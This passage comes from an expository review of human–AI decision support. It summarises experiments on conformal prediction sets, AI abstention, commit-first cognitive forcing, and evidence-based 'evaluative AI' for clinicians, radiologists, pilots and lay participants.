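A single answer was best when it was almost sure to be right. Sets were better on the hard altered images, largely because they grew long enough to include the right label 90 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the lists of ten. The coverage guarantee no longer held for altered images, so this result was partly luck. Even then, people with sets got about half of the labels wrong. On the images with the largest sets, they did no better than people without AI, who were right 52.2 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding predictions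 for such images might be better.

These were lay participants, and the evidence from experts is more limited. The radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues often followed a wrong first diagnosis on a ranked list, but the list always had five entries, so its length did not reflect uncertainty. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians assessed AI outlines of infected tissue on MRI scans. When they also saw the AI's uncertainty, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Neither figure measures how many errors they caught, and quicker reviews could mean they caught fewer.

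Other medical studies test the sets but not how doctors use them. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), conformal sets included the correct label for 79.7 percent of the cancer samples where the model's top answer was wrong. One breast cancer set left the tumour's HER2 status open, so a doctor would know to order further tests before choosing a treatment. This would plausibly help, but people often fail to pick the right answer even when it is on the screen. The sets may also differ from experts' own labels. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, the two matched exactly in only about a third of image tiles.

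### The cost of withholding an answer

An aid that abstains gives no prediction when its confidence is too low. Raising the minimum confidence makes the remaining answers more accurate but leaves more work for the expert. The table applies three rules to the earlier example of 1,000 diagnoses.

| Minimum confidence | Cases answered | Answers that are right | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld |
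|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 83.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 800 | 89.4% | 120 | 80 |
| 95% | 500 | 95.0% | 360 | 140 |

The strictest rule leaves the expert to diagnose 500 cases alone, including 160 of the 180 hard ones. Whether this helps depends on how well she would do with and without the weak answers. Developers often estimate this by simulation, using decisions that people made with no AI at all. Such a simulation assumes that an expert who sees the software abstain will behave as if it did not exist. (A related idea, sending whole cases to either a person or a machine, raises separate questions.)

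Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption on 259 clinicians. Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of them. They had no AI for the first three cases. For the other six, half saw an AI score for every disease. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong score and a few right ones. The results below cover only the decisions for which the AI's score was wrong or was one of these few right ones.

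| Outcome | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated patients who did not have the disease | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat patients who had it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed ones. The rise in missed treatments from 31 to 42 percent is statistically significant, but it is less certain than the comparison between the two AI groups because the cases without AI always came first. The rise matters for respiratory failure because leaving a patient untreated may do more harm than treating one unnecessarily.

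Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took the missing score as a sign that the patient did not have the disease. Alternatively, the remaining scores may have drawn attention to the other diseases. If the AI gave heart failure a high score and abstained on pneumonia, a doctor might settle on heart failure and forget that a patient can have both. The second explanation would not apply to an aid that gives either one answer or none.

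Experience with decision-support tools may help clinicians when the AI abstains. Abstention increased missed treatments by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. The experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, so their experience with the tools may not explain the difference.

The experiment also tested abstention under unusually favourable conditions. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so only about 11 percent of the withheld predictions were right. A real system can use only its confidence scores. In the example of 1,000 diagnoses, the 80 percent rule withholds 200 predictions, of which 120, or 60 percent, are right, so an expert would lose much more good advice.

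An aid that withholds a prediction can at least make clear that it has not ruled anything out. A blank screen could mean either "no sign of pneumonia" or "unable to tell", and the two call for different actions. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a paper on lung cancer, treats an ambiguous prediction set as a reason for closer monitoring or more tests, not as a prediction that treatment will fail. Clearer wording may not be enough, though. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment had to confirm, before they could continue, that the AI might abstain whether or not it predicted the disease, and they still missed more treatments.

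## The case for making the expert judge first

An aid can withhold its answer until the expert has made a judgement. The answer then cannot anchor that judgement, but the expert still gets help, which they would not if the aid withheld its answer entirely. Comparing the two answers also shows where they disagree. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the aid was much less reliable when the expert disagreed with it, so a second look is most worthwhile in those cases. An expert who sees the aid's answer first may drift towards it, which would hide some of these disagreements. However, the comparison cannot reveal cases where the expert and the aid have made the same error.

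Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes users think before they see or accept the machine's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists, diagnostic time-outs and a rule that doctors must exclude an alternative can interrupt a hasty diagnosis. Decision aids can do it in at least four ways:

- Commit first: the expert records an answer, then sees the aid's answer and may change their own.
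- Reveal on request: the aid's answer stays hidden until the expert asks for it.
- Enforced delay: the answer appears after a pause, during which the expert may start to form a view.
- Partial explanation: the answer appears immediately with only some of the reasoning, and the expert has to work out the rest.

Only requiring the expert to judge first guarantees that they give an answer before seeing the machine's. If the machine's answer is available on request, users can ask for it straight away, and if it is delayed, they can spend the wait on something else. A partial explanation arrives with the machine's verdict, so it may encourage users to check the verdict but cannot prevent anchoring.

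### The meal experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the first three designs on 199 US crowd workers (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021). Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient in 75 percent of meals. In the rest, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

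| Outcome | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The rise from 8 to 27 percent was about two thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.66), and the fall in overreliance was smaller (d = 0.36). When the replacement also had to be right, correct answers rose only from 3 to 9 percent (d = 0.37), and the fall in overreliance could have been due to chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

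Forcing barely changed accuracy over all meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 percent, which cancelled most of the gain on meals where the AI was wrong. People remained well below the AI's accuracy of 75 percent, and when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people who had no AI.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Their evidence is correlational. People who liked and trusted the system less did better when the AI was wrong, but they may have liked it less because they noticed its mistakes. Average willingness to use the system frequently was 3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without, a difference that could be due to chance. However, people found the forcing designs significantly more complex.

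The experiment also measured Need for Cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Forcing reduced overreliance from 77 to 57 percent among people in the upper half. In the lower half, overreliance fell from 50 to 37 percent, which was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already enjoy thinking, and could widen the gap between the groups. This conclusion is not clear-cut, because both halves became much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, by 21 and 17 points. The upper half liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while the lower half rated them about equally.

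Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing may have worked by making the task harder, which would fit their view that people weigh the effort of each option. On that view, someone who has already worked out an answer saves little effort by deferring to the AI. The benefit should then disappear if users can enter a careless first answer just to see the AI's, as a busy doctor might.

### Reading order among radiologists

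In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the commit-first design on experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight saw it only after giving a provisional diagnosis. The AI showed its confidence in every finding and put a red flag on those at 60 percent or above.

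The flag allowed a test of anchoring. Radiologists who saw the AI first reported 20 percent of the findings just below the threshold and 48 percent of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. In the commit-first group, the jump was 15 points, from 25 to 40 percent. That group rarely changed its diagnoses after seeing the flags, so most of its jump probably came from the X-rays themselves. This leaves roughly 13 points as the effect of seeing the flag early. The effect was mostly on non-urgent findings. For flagged critical findings, the groups differed by only 2 points.

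Committing to a judgement first prevented some anchoring but did not make the radiologists more accurate overall. Those who committed first were right about 90 percent of findings, compared with 91 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first and 94 percent for the AI alone. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, those who committed first did better than the AI-first group when the AI was wrong (66 percent against 62) and worse when it was right (94 percent against 96).

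The main reason seems to be that the radiologists who judged first stuck to their initial answers. They revised only 5 percent of the diagnoses that differed from the AI's. Their final answers still differed from the AI's on 11 percent of findings. The accuracy figures, which treat the majority vote of earlier expert readers as correct, imply that the AI was right in about two thirds of those cases. So the disagreements were informative, but the radiologists made little use of them. This resembles the self-anchoring in the MRI study by Campagner and colleagues. Committing first may also have made the radiologists less likely to want help. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 9 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent in the AI-first group, although these figures are imprecise.

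Surprisingly, both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although reading times varied so much that the study could have missed a modest slowdown from committing first. The commit-first group still rated the AI's help with speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group, and found the AI useful for 17 percent of images, compared with 36 percent. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished case is tiresome in the same way as an interruption. Hospital staff could therefore resist this design even if it took no extra time.

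### Advice only after a disagreement

A less demanding version shows the AI's answer only when it contradicts the user's. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* with 86 laypeople, who judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right on 92.5 percent of the pairs. The table, calculated from the study's figures, shows how often people's answers matched the AI's.

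| Answers compared with the AI's | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answers, before any advice | 89.4% | 25.6% |
| Final answers, advice only after a disagreement | 95.7% | 37.6% |
| Final answers, advice shown from the start | 94.0% | 28.3% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce overreliance, partly because people followed it less often when it contradicted their first answer. But only people who already disagreed with the AI saw this advice, so a lower rate of agreement is unsurprising. Across all decisions, the delayed advice moved more people to the AI's answer than advice shown from the start did, including when the AI was wrong. An alert that appears only after a disagreement may itself suggest to users that they made a mistake.

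Overall accuracy was 93.2 percent with the alerts and 92.3 percent with advice from the start, a difference that could be due to chance. The alerts also could not help with about a quarter of the AI's errors, because the user had already made the same mistake.

In another of the experiments, 80 people saw the AI's answer only when they asked for it, and were about as accurate as when they always saw it. They asked on 27 percent of pairs and readily followed the advice, but they missed correct advice they had not requested.

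These laypeople switched in 44 percent of disagreements, compared with 5 percent for the veterinary radiologists. The tasks were very different. The laypeople had little reason to trust their own judgement of strangers' faces, while the radiologists were doing a version of their daily work. Still, the contrast is a reason not to assume that a design tested on crowd workers will affect specialists in the same way.

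### Partial explanations

Partial explanations avoid the need to reopen a finished case. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested them. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network of points joined by lines of different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a full one or a partial one. For a path, a partial explanation might add up some of the distances and leave the user to add the rest.

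Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions, though the results varied with task difficulty and people's Need for Cognition. *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) treats this variation between users as an unsolved problem for any design that prompts people to reason for themselves. Both tasks also suit the method unusually well, because users can fill in the missing reasoning from what is on the screen. A doctor given half of the argument for a diagnosis may need another test to supply the rest.

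### Time pressure

Judging first takes effort, so requiring it might fail when people are in a hurry. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) studied this with logic puzzles in which 316 laypeople used a list of rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one scored 0.5, and the AI alone averaged 0.70. Half the participants saw timers prompting them to finish each puzzle within a minute.

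| Design | Timer | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Followed a wrong or inferior suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer first | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Commit first | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| AI's answer first | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Commit first | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without time pressure, the two designs did not differ significantly. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's answer first followed many more of its bad suggestions than without a timer, while those who committed to an answer first followed only slightly more. Committing first reduced overreliance most when people were hurried, but it also added the most time then, at 14 seconds per puzzle.

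Whether committing first is worthwhile depends on how else the time could be used. At these speeds, someone working for 20 minutes would finish about 29 puzzles if they saw the AI's answer first and 22 if they committed to their own answer first, for total scores of roughly 22 and 17. In a crowded emergency department, the extra delay could harm waiting patients. It would be easier to justify for a decision such as whether to operate, where a single mistake can do serious harm.

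### Friction for risky cases

An obvious response to these drawbacks is to use forcing only where it is likely to help. *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (Raees, Khan and colleagues, 2026) calls user engagement "a precious commodity", notes that demanding it has downsides, and criticises the field for using unrealistic decisions. In a companion review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis count seven in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which it had a negative effect and six with no explicit effect. Not all of these interventions were forms of forcing, but the tally gives little support for adding extra steps to every case.

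In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues found that committing to an answer before seeing the AI's helped the half of participants who overrelied more, raising their accuracy on hard puzzles under time pressure from 55 to 70 percent. The other half did about as well when they saw the AI's answer first, and were faster. People's overreliance in the first half of the session predicted their overreliance in the second, so an aid could use early behaviour to choose who should answer first. Nobody in the experiment used an aid that adapted in this way.

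Requiring experts to judge first on only some cases may also make them less careful on the rest. Without a timer, participants given a random mix of AI-first, commit-first and no-AI cases followed bad suggestions shown at the outset more often than those who always saw the AI's answer first.

An aid also has to identify the risky cases. If it adds friction only when its confidence is low, it will add none to its confident mistakes. A hospital could instead add friction based on how serious the decision is. Fogliato and colleagues suggest showing the AI's answer from the start, but asking radiologists for written reasons when they disagree with a confident AI about a critical finding. The hospital could also require a second radiologist's opinion instead, much as some child welfare hotlines require a supervisor's approval before staff screen out a call about a child at high risk of being placed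 outside the home. Either rule makes disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing, so it could increase overreliance. Asking for reasons in all critical cases would avoid this bias but take more work.

An AI that stays silent in routine cases may help preserve experts' attention. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found that selective advice kept people who considered themselves experts willing to engage with the AI over time, but reduced engagement among others. A junior doctor may therefore need a different design from a consultant.

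Even with careful timing, an expert who must commit to a judgement first gets no help while forming it. A doctor who has not thought of a rare disease would benefit most from a prompt before ordering tests and settling on an answer. An aid could give this prompt without a verdict, by supplying evidence for the doctor to weigh.

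## The case for giving evidence instead of a recommendation

QMR supplied evidence without a verdict when it critiqued a diagnosis that the doctor had proposed. The computer scientist Tim Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*, wants aids for difficult decisions to work this way in general, an approach he calls evaluative AI. (He is not the Miller who developed QMR.)

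### Bluster and Prudence

Miller asks the reader to imagine two friends who have both shown excellent judgement on hard decisions. Bluster always says which option is best, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you plan to do and gives you the evidence for and against it. Prudence will do the same for any other option you suggest, but never says which is best. In a survey at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. However, the name "Bluster" is not neutral, and the survey did not test which friend would lead people to better decisions.

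Miller first objects that Bluster takes control away from the person deciding. Suppose a dermatologist suspects melanoma, and the software gives a diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma. It may list its reasons and explain why melanoma is less likely. It will not set out the strongest case for melanoma, or compare melanoma with a third diagnosis she is considering. If she is unconvinced, she can reject the software's answer, but it has not helped her assess the diagnoses she had in mind.

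The other complaint is that recommendations do not fit the way experts think. Miller relies on Klein's research, which found that experts use intuition to narrow a problem to a few likely options and then look for evidence about each one. If the software gives a recommendation, the dermatologist has to work out why it gave that answer and whether its reasoning was sound, as well as explain the lesion. Evidence about the lesion would help her explain it. Miller therefore thinks that cognitive forcing does not go far enough, because an aid that makes the expert answer first still follows Bluster's approach of giving a recommendation.

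He also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This supports critiquing an expert's hypothesis, and suggests that a neutral list of possibilities might not help much. But these trainees looked for the contrary evidence themselves, and doctors who receive it from a program may not take it as seriously.

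Miller sketches an interface that helps a doctor choose among seven possible diagnoses for a skin lesion. The program highlights the three most likely, and the doctor chooses one to examine. The evidence for basal cell carcinoma might be the lesion's colour, scarring, position on the back and occasional bleeding. Its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour would count against the diagnosis. The doctor could then look at the evidence for and against melanoma, and decide between the two.

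He recommends this approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable for the result and has time to explore the options. He accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale. The approach would therefore be a poor fit for a radiologist with a long list of screening mammograms, or for a doctor in an emergency who has only seconds to act.

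Miller also concedes that evaluative AI is unlikely to reduce mental effort, since people like recommendations partly because they leave less to think about. People who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too. He hopes that they will pay more attention when they can choose which options to examine and reason as they naturally do, a hypothesis that experiments can test.

### Weight of evidence

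To give evidence for and against a hypothesis, software needs a way to measure it. One measure is the weight of evidence, which compares how common a finding is when the hypothesis is true with how common it is when the hypothesis is false. For a finding e and a hypothesis h, it is

log[P(e|h) / P(e|not h)].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. A weight of zero means the finding is equally common whether or not the hypothesis is true, so the doctor learns nothing from it.

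In an invented example, 10 percent of the skin lesions that a clinic sees are malignant. An irregular edge appears in 60 percent of malignant lesions and 15 percent of benign ones, a ratio of 4. An even colour appears in 20 percent of malignant lesions and 50 percent of benign ones, a ratio of 0.4. The table applies these rates to 2,000 lesions, assuming the two signs are independent within each group.

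| Lesions | Malignant | Benign | Share malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |
| With an irregular edge | 120 | 270 | 31% |
| With an even colour | 40 | 900 | 4% |
| With both signs | 24 | 135 | 15% |

The last row also follows from the ratios. The odds of malignancy start at 1 to 9. Multiplying 4 by 0.4 gives 1.6, so the odds become 1.6 to 9, a probability of about 15 percent. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. In base 2, the irregular edge has a weight of +2.0 and the even colour −1.3, for a total of +0.7. Software can show these weights as bars pointing in opposite directions, so the doctor can see roughly how they balance.

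The total is positive, so the findings make malignancy more likely, yet 85 percent of lesions with both signs are benign. The weights measure only how far the findings should change the doctor's estimate, and she also needs to know how common malignancy was before the findings were considered. A display that showed only the bars could alarm a doctor who forgot this.

Adding the weights can also give the wrong answer if the signs are related. Suppose that only 27, rather than 135, of the 270 benign lesions with an irregular edge also have an even colour. Each sign could still be as common as before in benign lesions overall. But among lesions with both signs, 24 would now be malignant and 27 benign, so the chance of malignancy would be 47 percent instead of 15 percent. Signs could realistically be related in this way because "benign" covers several conditions, each with its own typical combination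 of signs.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a working version of the skin-lesion idea in *Visual Evaluative AI*. The user uploads an image and picks any of seven diagnoses, and the program shows how strongly each visual feature counts for or against it. In one version, the features have names, such as "regular pigmentation". In the other, the program finds the features itself and labels them only with numbers, so the doctor has to work out what "Feature 3" means from a marked area on the image and five similar examples. On 140 test images, the best versions were about as accurate as the ordinary neural network they were based on, so showing the evidence need not reduce accuracy much. The test involved no doctors, so it did not measure whether the evidence would improve a diagnosis.

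### House prices

The same team (Le, Miller and colleagues) tested weight of evidence using a simpler task in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). They asked 302 lay participants to judge whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price, based on six features such as its age and location. Participants divided 100 points between the three prices according to how likely they thought each was. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

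One group saw the AI's prediction and the weight of evidence for that price. A second group saw the same evidence but not the prediction. The third group used the evaluative design, which showed evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction. The table gives each group's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. A lower score is better.

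| What participants saw | Brier score | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 0.29 | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence with the prediction hidden | 0.30 | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence on all three prices | 0.27 | 53% | 24% |

People who had evidence on every price made significantly better judgements than either of the other groups, and took no longer. Le and colleagues describe the last two columns as overreliance and underreliance, but two of the groups never saw the AI's prediction, and nobody judged the houses without AI. Some of the agreement may therefore be shared error, as in the earlier example of 100 cases.

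As with oracle-style aids, the balance of benefit and harm depends on the AI's error rate. Compared with a recommendation, the evaluative design reduced agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points, but increased disagreement with right ones by about 7. Even in the best case, where everyone who stopped agreeing with a wrong prediction chose the right price instead, the evaluative design would produce more right answers only if the AI was wrong at least 24 percent of the time, assuming these rates stayed the same.

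In a second experiment, 95 other people explained their choices in writing. Those with the evaluative design mentioned the evidence more often than those in the other groups, who tended to rely on the features of the house. They also noticed when two prices had similar support, which a single recommendation would have hidden. This is what Miller hoped for, but it also made people vulnerable to misleading evidence. For one house, the true price was high, but all the evidence favoured a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone in the evaluative group chose medium.

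### Incomes

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In the study, 375 lay participants in Germany estimated how likely it was that each of four people earned more than the median income. They had 20 facts about each person, including age, education and part-time status, and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates. The AI's predictions were correct for 75 percent of the people in the sample.

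| What participants saw | Brier score | Seconds per person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.20 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.17 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against, always visible | 0.19 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.20 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.23 | 52 |

The last row shows the evaluative design, in which participants clicked one button for evidence that the person's income was above the median and another for evidence that it was not. This group had the worst average score, not much better than the 0.25 that always answering 50 percent would earn. The differences in score could be due to chance, because each participant made only four estimates. The differences in time were clearer, and all three groups with evidence were significantly slower than the groups with only a recommendation or no AI.

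Only 57 of the 91 participants with the evaluative design opened the evidence for every person. When participants described how they had reached their estimates, those without AI mentioned about three facts on average, such as a university degree, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative group. Kornowicz suspects that participants with any kind of AI handed over some of their thinking to it. They may instead have mentioned fewer facts because they had another source of information to write about, but the result gives no sign that evidence made people examine the facts more closely than a recommendation did.

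The experiment was also a limited test of Miller's idea because it offered only two possible answers. Evidence against one was also evidence for the other, so participants had no other hypotheses to explore. A program that gives evidence for and against each option is more useful to a dermatologist choosing between seven diagnoses.

### Word puzzles and the threshold for saying yes

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for effects that overall accuracy might hide. They gave 290 people in the UK 20 puzzles, each with 16 words, and asked whether a particular theme connected some of the words. Many words were there to mislead. The AI, whose answers the researchers had prepared with GPT-4, was right 70 percent of the time. Participants had one of five interfaces:

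- no AI
- a recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty
- a recommendation with a tool for exploring other interpretations
- evidence and uncertainty to explore, with no recommendation.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups. People given evidence but no recommendation were the slowest, at 49 seconds per puzzle, and those given only a recommendation were the fastest, at 29 seconds.

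Benk and Miller then used signal detection theory to separate two things that determine a person's errors. Let H be the share of real themes that the person accepts, and F the share of absent themes that they accept. Z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), measures how well the person can tell real themes from absent ones. The criterion, c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)], measures how much evidence they need before they accept a theme. A criterion of zero is neutral, and a positive one means that the person is reluctant to accept themes.

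Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the interfaces, but the criterion did. It was 1.16 without AI, and fell by 0.19 with a recommendation, 0.34 with an explained recommendation and 0.21 with a recommendation and the exploration tool. The drop of 0.09 with evidence alone was not significant. A person with a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion of 1.16 would accept 25 percent of real themes and 5 percent of absent ones. If an explained recommendation lowered their criterion to 0.82, they would accept 37 percent of real themes and 9 percent of absent ones.

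Benk and Miller call this change a hidden bias, and give the example of a forensic analyst who needs less evidence to identify a suspect. But a baseline of 1.16 is far from neutral. People without AI were missing most of the real themes, and recommendations moved them closer to neutral. If half the puzzles had a real theme, the accuracy of the person in the example would rise from 60 to 64 percent. The experiment shows that recommendations changed the threshold, but not that they made it worse, because the right threshold depends on the task. An analyst who might accuse an innocent person has good reason to keep a high threshold, but a doctor looking for cancer may want a lower one.

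The advantage of giving only evidence is also uncertain. Evidence alone and a plain recommendation differed by only 0.10 in their effect on the criterion, and each estimate had a standard error of about 0.06. The difference between evidence alone and an explained recommendation is larger and more convincing. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but the same shift in criterion. But all their participants were lay people, so this result is not evidence about forensic analysts or doctors.

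### Why the three experiments disagree

The main conflict is over whether evidence improves people's judgements.

| Experiment | AI accuracy | Judgements with evidence, compared with a recommendation | Time with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | 50% | Better | About the same |
| Kornowicz | 75% | No significant difference | 26% longer |
| Benk and Miller | 70% | No significant difference | 68% longer |

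The AI's accuracy could explain much of this. By the calculation above, the design that worked for house prices would stop being useful once the AI was right about 76 percent of the time, and the AI's accuracy in the other two experiments was close to that. When an AI is wrong half the time, any design that makes people less likely to follow it can easily improve their decisions.

The experiments also differed in how they presented the evidence. The people judging house prices saw some evidence without asking for it, and Kornowicz suggests that this may have anchored them. In his own experiment, people did somewhat better when the evidence was always visible than when they had to click for it, though the difference could be due to chance. If users choose what to look at and when, as Miller wants, some of them will not look at the evidence.

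Miller is also an author of two of the three papers, including the one with the clearest positive result. The most useful next test of the design on lay people would be an independent replication of the house-price experiment with a more accurate AI and an unaided group. It would not show whether experts, who have more hypotheses of their own to test, benefit more from the evidence than lay people do.

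### Continuous support for airline pilots

When an aircraft cannot reach its destination, the pilots have to choose another airport. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested aids for this decision on 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. All the aids had a table of nearby airports, with details such as the weather, the runway and the fuel that would be left on arrival. Eight pilots used each version:

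- The baseline version had the table and nothing more.
- The recommendation version ranked the airports in an emergency and recommended up to three.
- The continuous version recommended nothing, but marked possible problems in yellow or red throughout the flight, and adjusted the marks if an emergency occurred.
- The combined version marked problems during normal flight and gave recommendations in an emergency.

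Continuous support is based on the idea that good pilots are always preparing for trouble. They keep track of which airports they could use, so in an emergency they can start from what they already know. Zhang and colleagues call this forward reasoning, from the situation to a decision. A sudden recommendation encourages pilots to reason backward, starting with the answer and checking it for problems.

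In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed because of a power cut, and the aid recommended Hanover. Hanover looked like a good choice, but many other aircraft would be heading there too, and the aid did not account for traffic. One of the eight pilots with the baseline version chose Hanover without thinking about traffic, compared with six with recommendations, four with continuous support and three with the combined version. Only the difference between recommendations and the baseline was statistically significant. With eight pilots in each group, the results cannot show whether continuous support is safer than a recommendation.

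Pilots also decided no faster with recommendations than with continuous support. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than those with the baseline. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with the combined version were 82 seconds faster than those with only recommendations, a difference of borderline significance. Many pilots with the combined version had already picked an airport for an urgent diversion, so the recommendation just confirmed their plan. Pilots who had not prepared with the aid had to check the recommendation first.

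Preparation helped less when the emergency was of a different kind. Pilots had mostly planned for a quick landing, which was little use when Hamburg closed, because they had plenty of time to find an airport near their destination. The engine failure also took several minutes to deal with, and the aircraft had moved by then, so the pilots had to get their bearings again.

The success of the combined version is some evidence against a strict reading of Miller's argument, because it suggests that a recommendation can be useful to experts who have already been working with the relevant evidence. Of the 32 pilots, 17 found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Thirty valued the table for putting so much information in one place. This benefit came mostly from collecting facts that pilots now have to look up in several places, and even the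 version without AI provided it.

### Eight kinds of cue in intensive care

Some decisions in treating sepsis may have no single right answer. Doctors can raise a patient's blood pressure with fluids or with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Later they may need to give diuretics to remove excess fluid. Each treatment can do harm, and guidelines cannot settle every case. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) therefore studied how different pieces of information affect a doctor's thinking, without scoring the final decisions as right or wrong.

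They built a program that finds the 100 most similar past patients and uses them to produce eight kinds of cue:

- features that the patient shares with similar patients
- features that are unusual for such a patient
- a risk score, such as the chance of dying in hospital
- whether that risk differs between treatment plans
- how often doctors chose a particular plan for similar patients
- whether most of those doctors chose the same plan
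- the mere mention of a plan
- a recommended plan.

Twenty-five physicians in specialist training thought aloud while deciding how to treat four complicated patients from real hospital records. Each physician saw a different combination of AI cues for each of three patients and had no AI for the fourth.

One patient, a man in his 70s, had been in intensive care for two days and needed more and more oxygen, possibly because of excess fluid in his body. Every version of the AI mentioned diuretics in some way. Of the 19 physicians who saw a mention, 12 considered giving diuretics, and nine of those gave them. Of the six physicians who had no AI, one considered diuretics. One physician said that the option would not necessarily have come to mind otherwise.

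This could be the kind of prompt an expert needs, but the numbers are small. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the result could plausibly be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the prompt improved the treatment. The doctors who originally treated the man gave neither fluids nor diuretics, and the study did not measure what would have happened to him under another plan.

Other cues made physicians think harder without recommending a treatment. For a woman with low blood pressure, the program listed a history of heart valve disease as unusual. Such a history is a reason to be careful with fluids, but a recent scan showed no valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the cue spent extra time on the contradiction and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six without AI gave her more than a litre. By contrast, features that the patient shared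 with similar patients had no visible influence on anyone.

Information about what other doctors had done could be persuasive. One physician was inclined to stop fluids and give diuretics, then noticed that almost nobody had done so for similar patients, and looked for another way to deal with the excess fluid. But physicians also rejected many of the AI's suggestions, and sometimes found a better justification for their own plan while explaining why the AI was wrong.

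Sivaraman and colleagues also observed and interviewed intensive care teams in four hospitals. Doctors saw little use for new insights where they already had a protocol to follow, such as starting antibiotics promptly. They were more interested in help with decisions that vary between doctors, such as how much fluid to give or when to withdraw treatments as a patient recovers. This fits Miller's view that evaluative AI suits some decisions better than others, though it puts more weight on how much discretion the doctor has. Several physicians were also annoyed by options that no sensible doctor would choose, so an aid that examined every possibility with equal care would waste their time.

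### Whether choosing the evidence steers the expert

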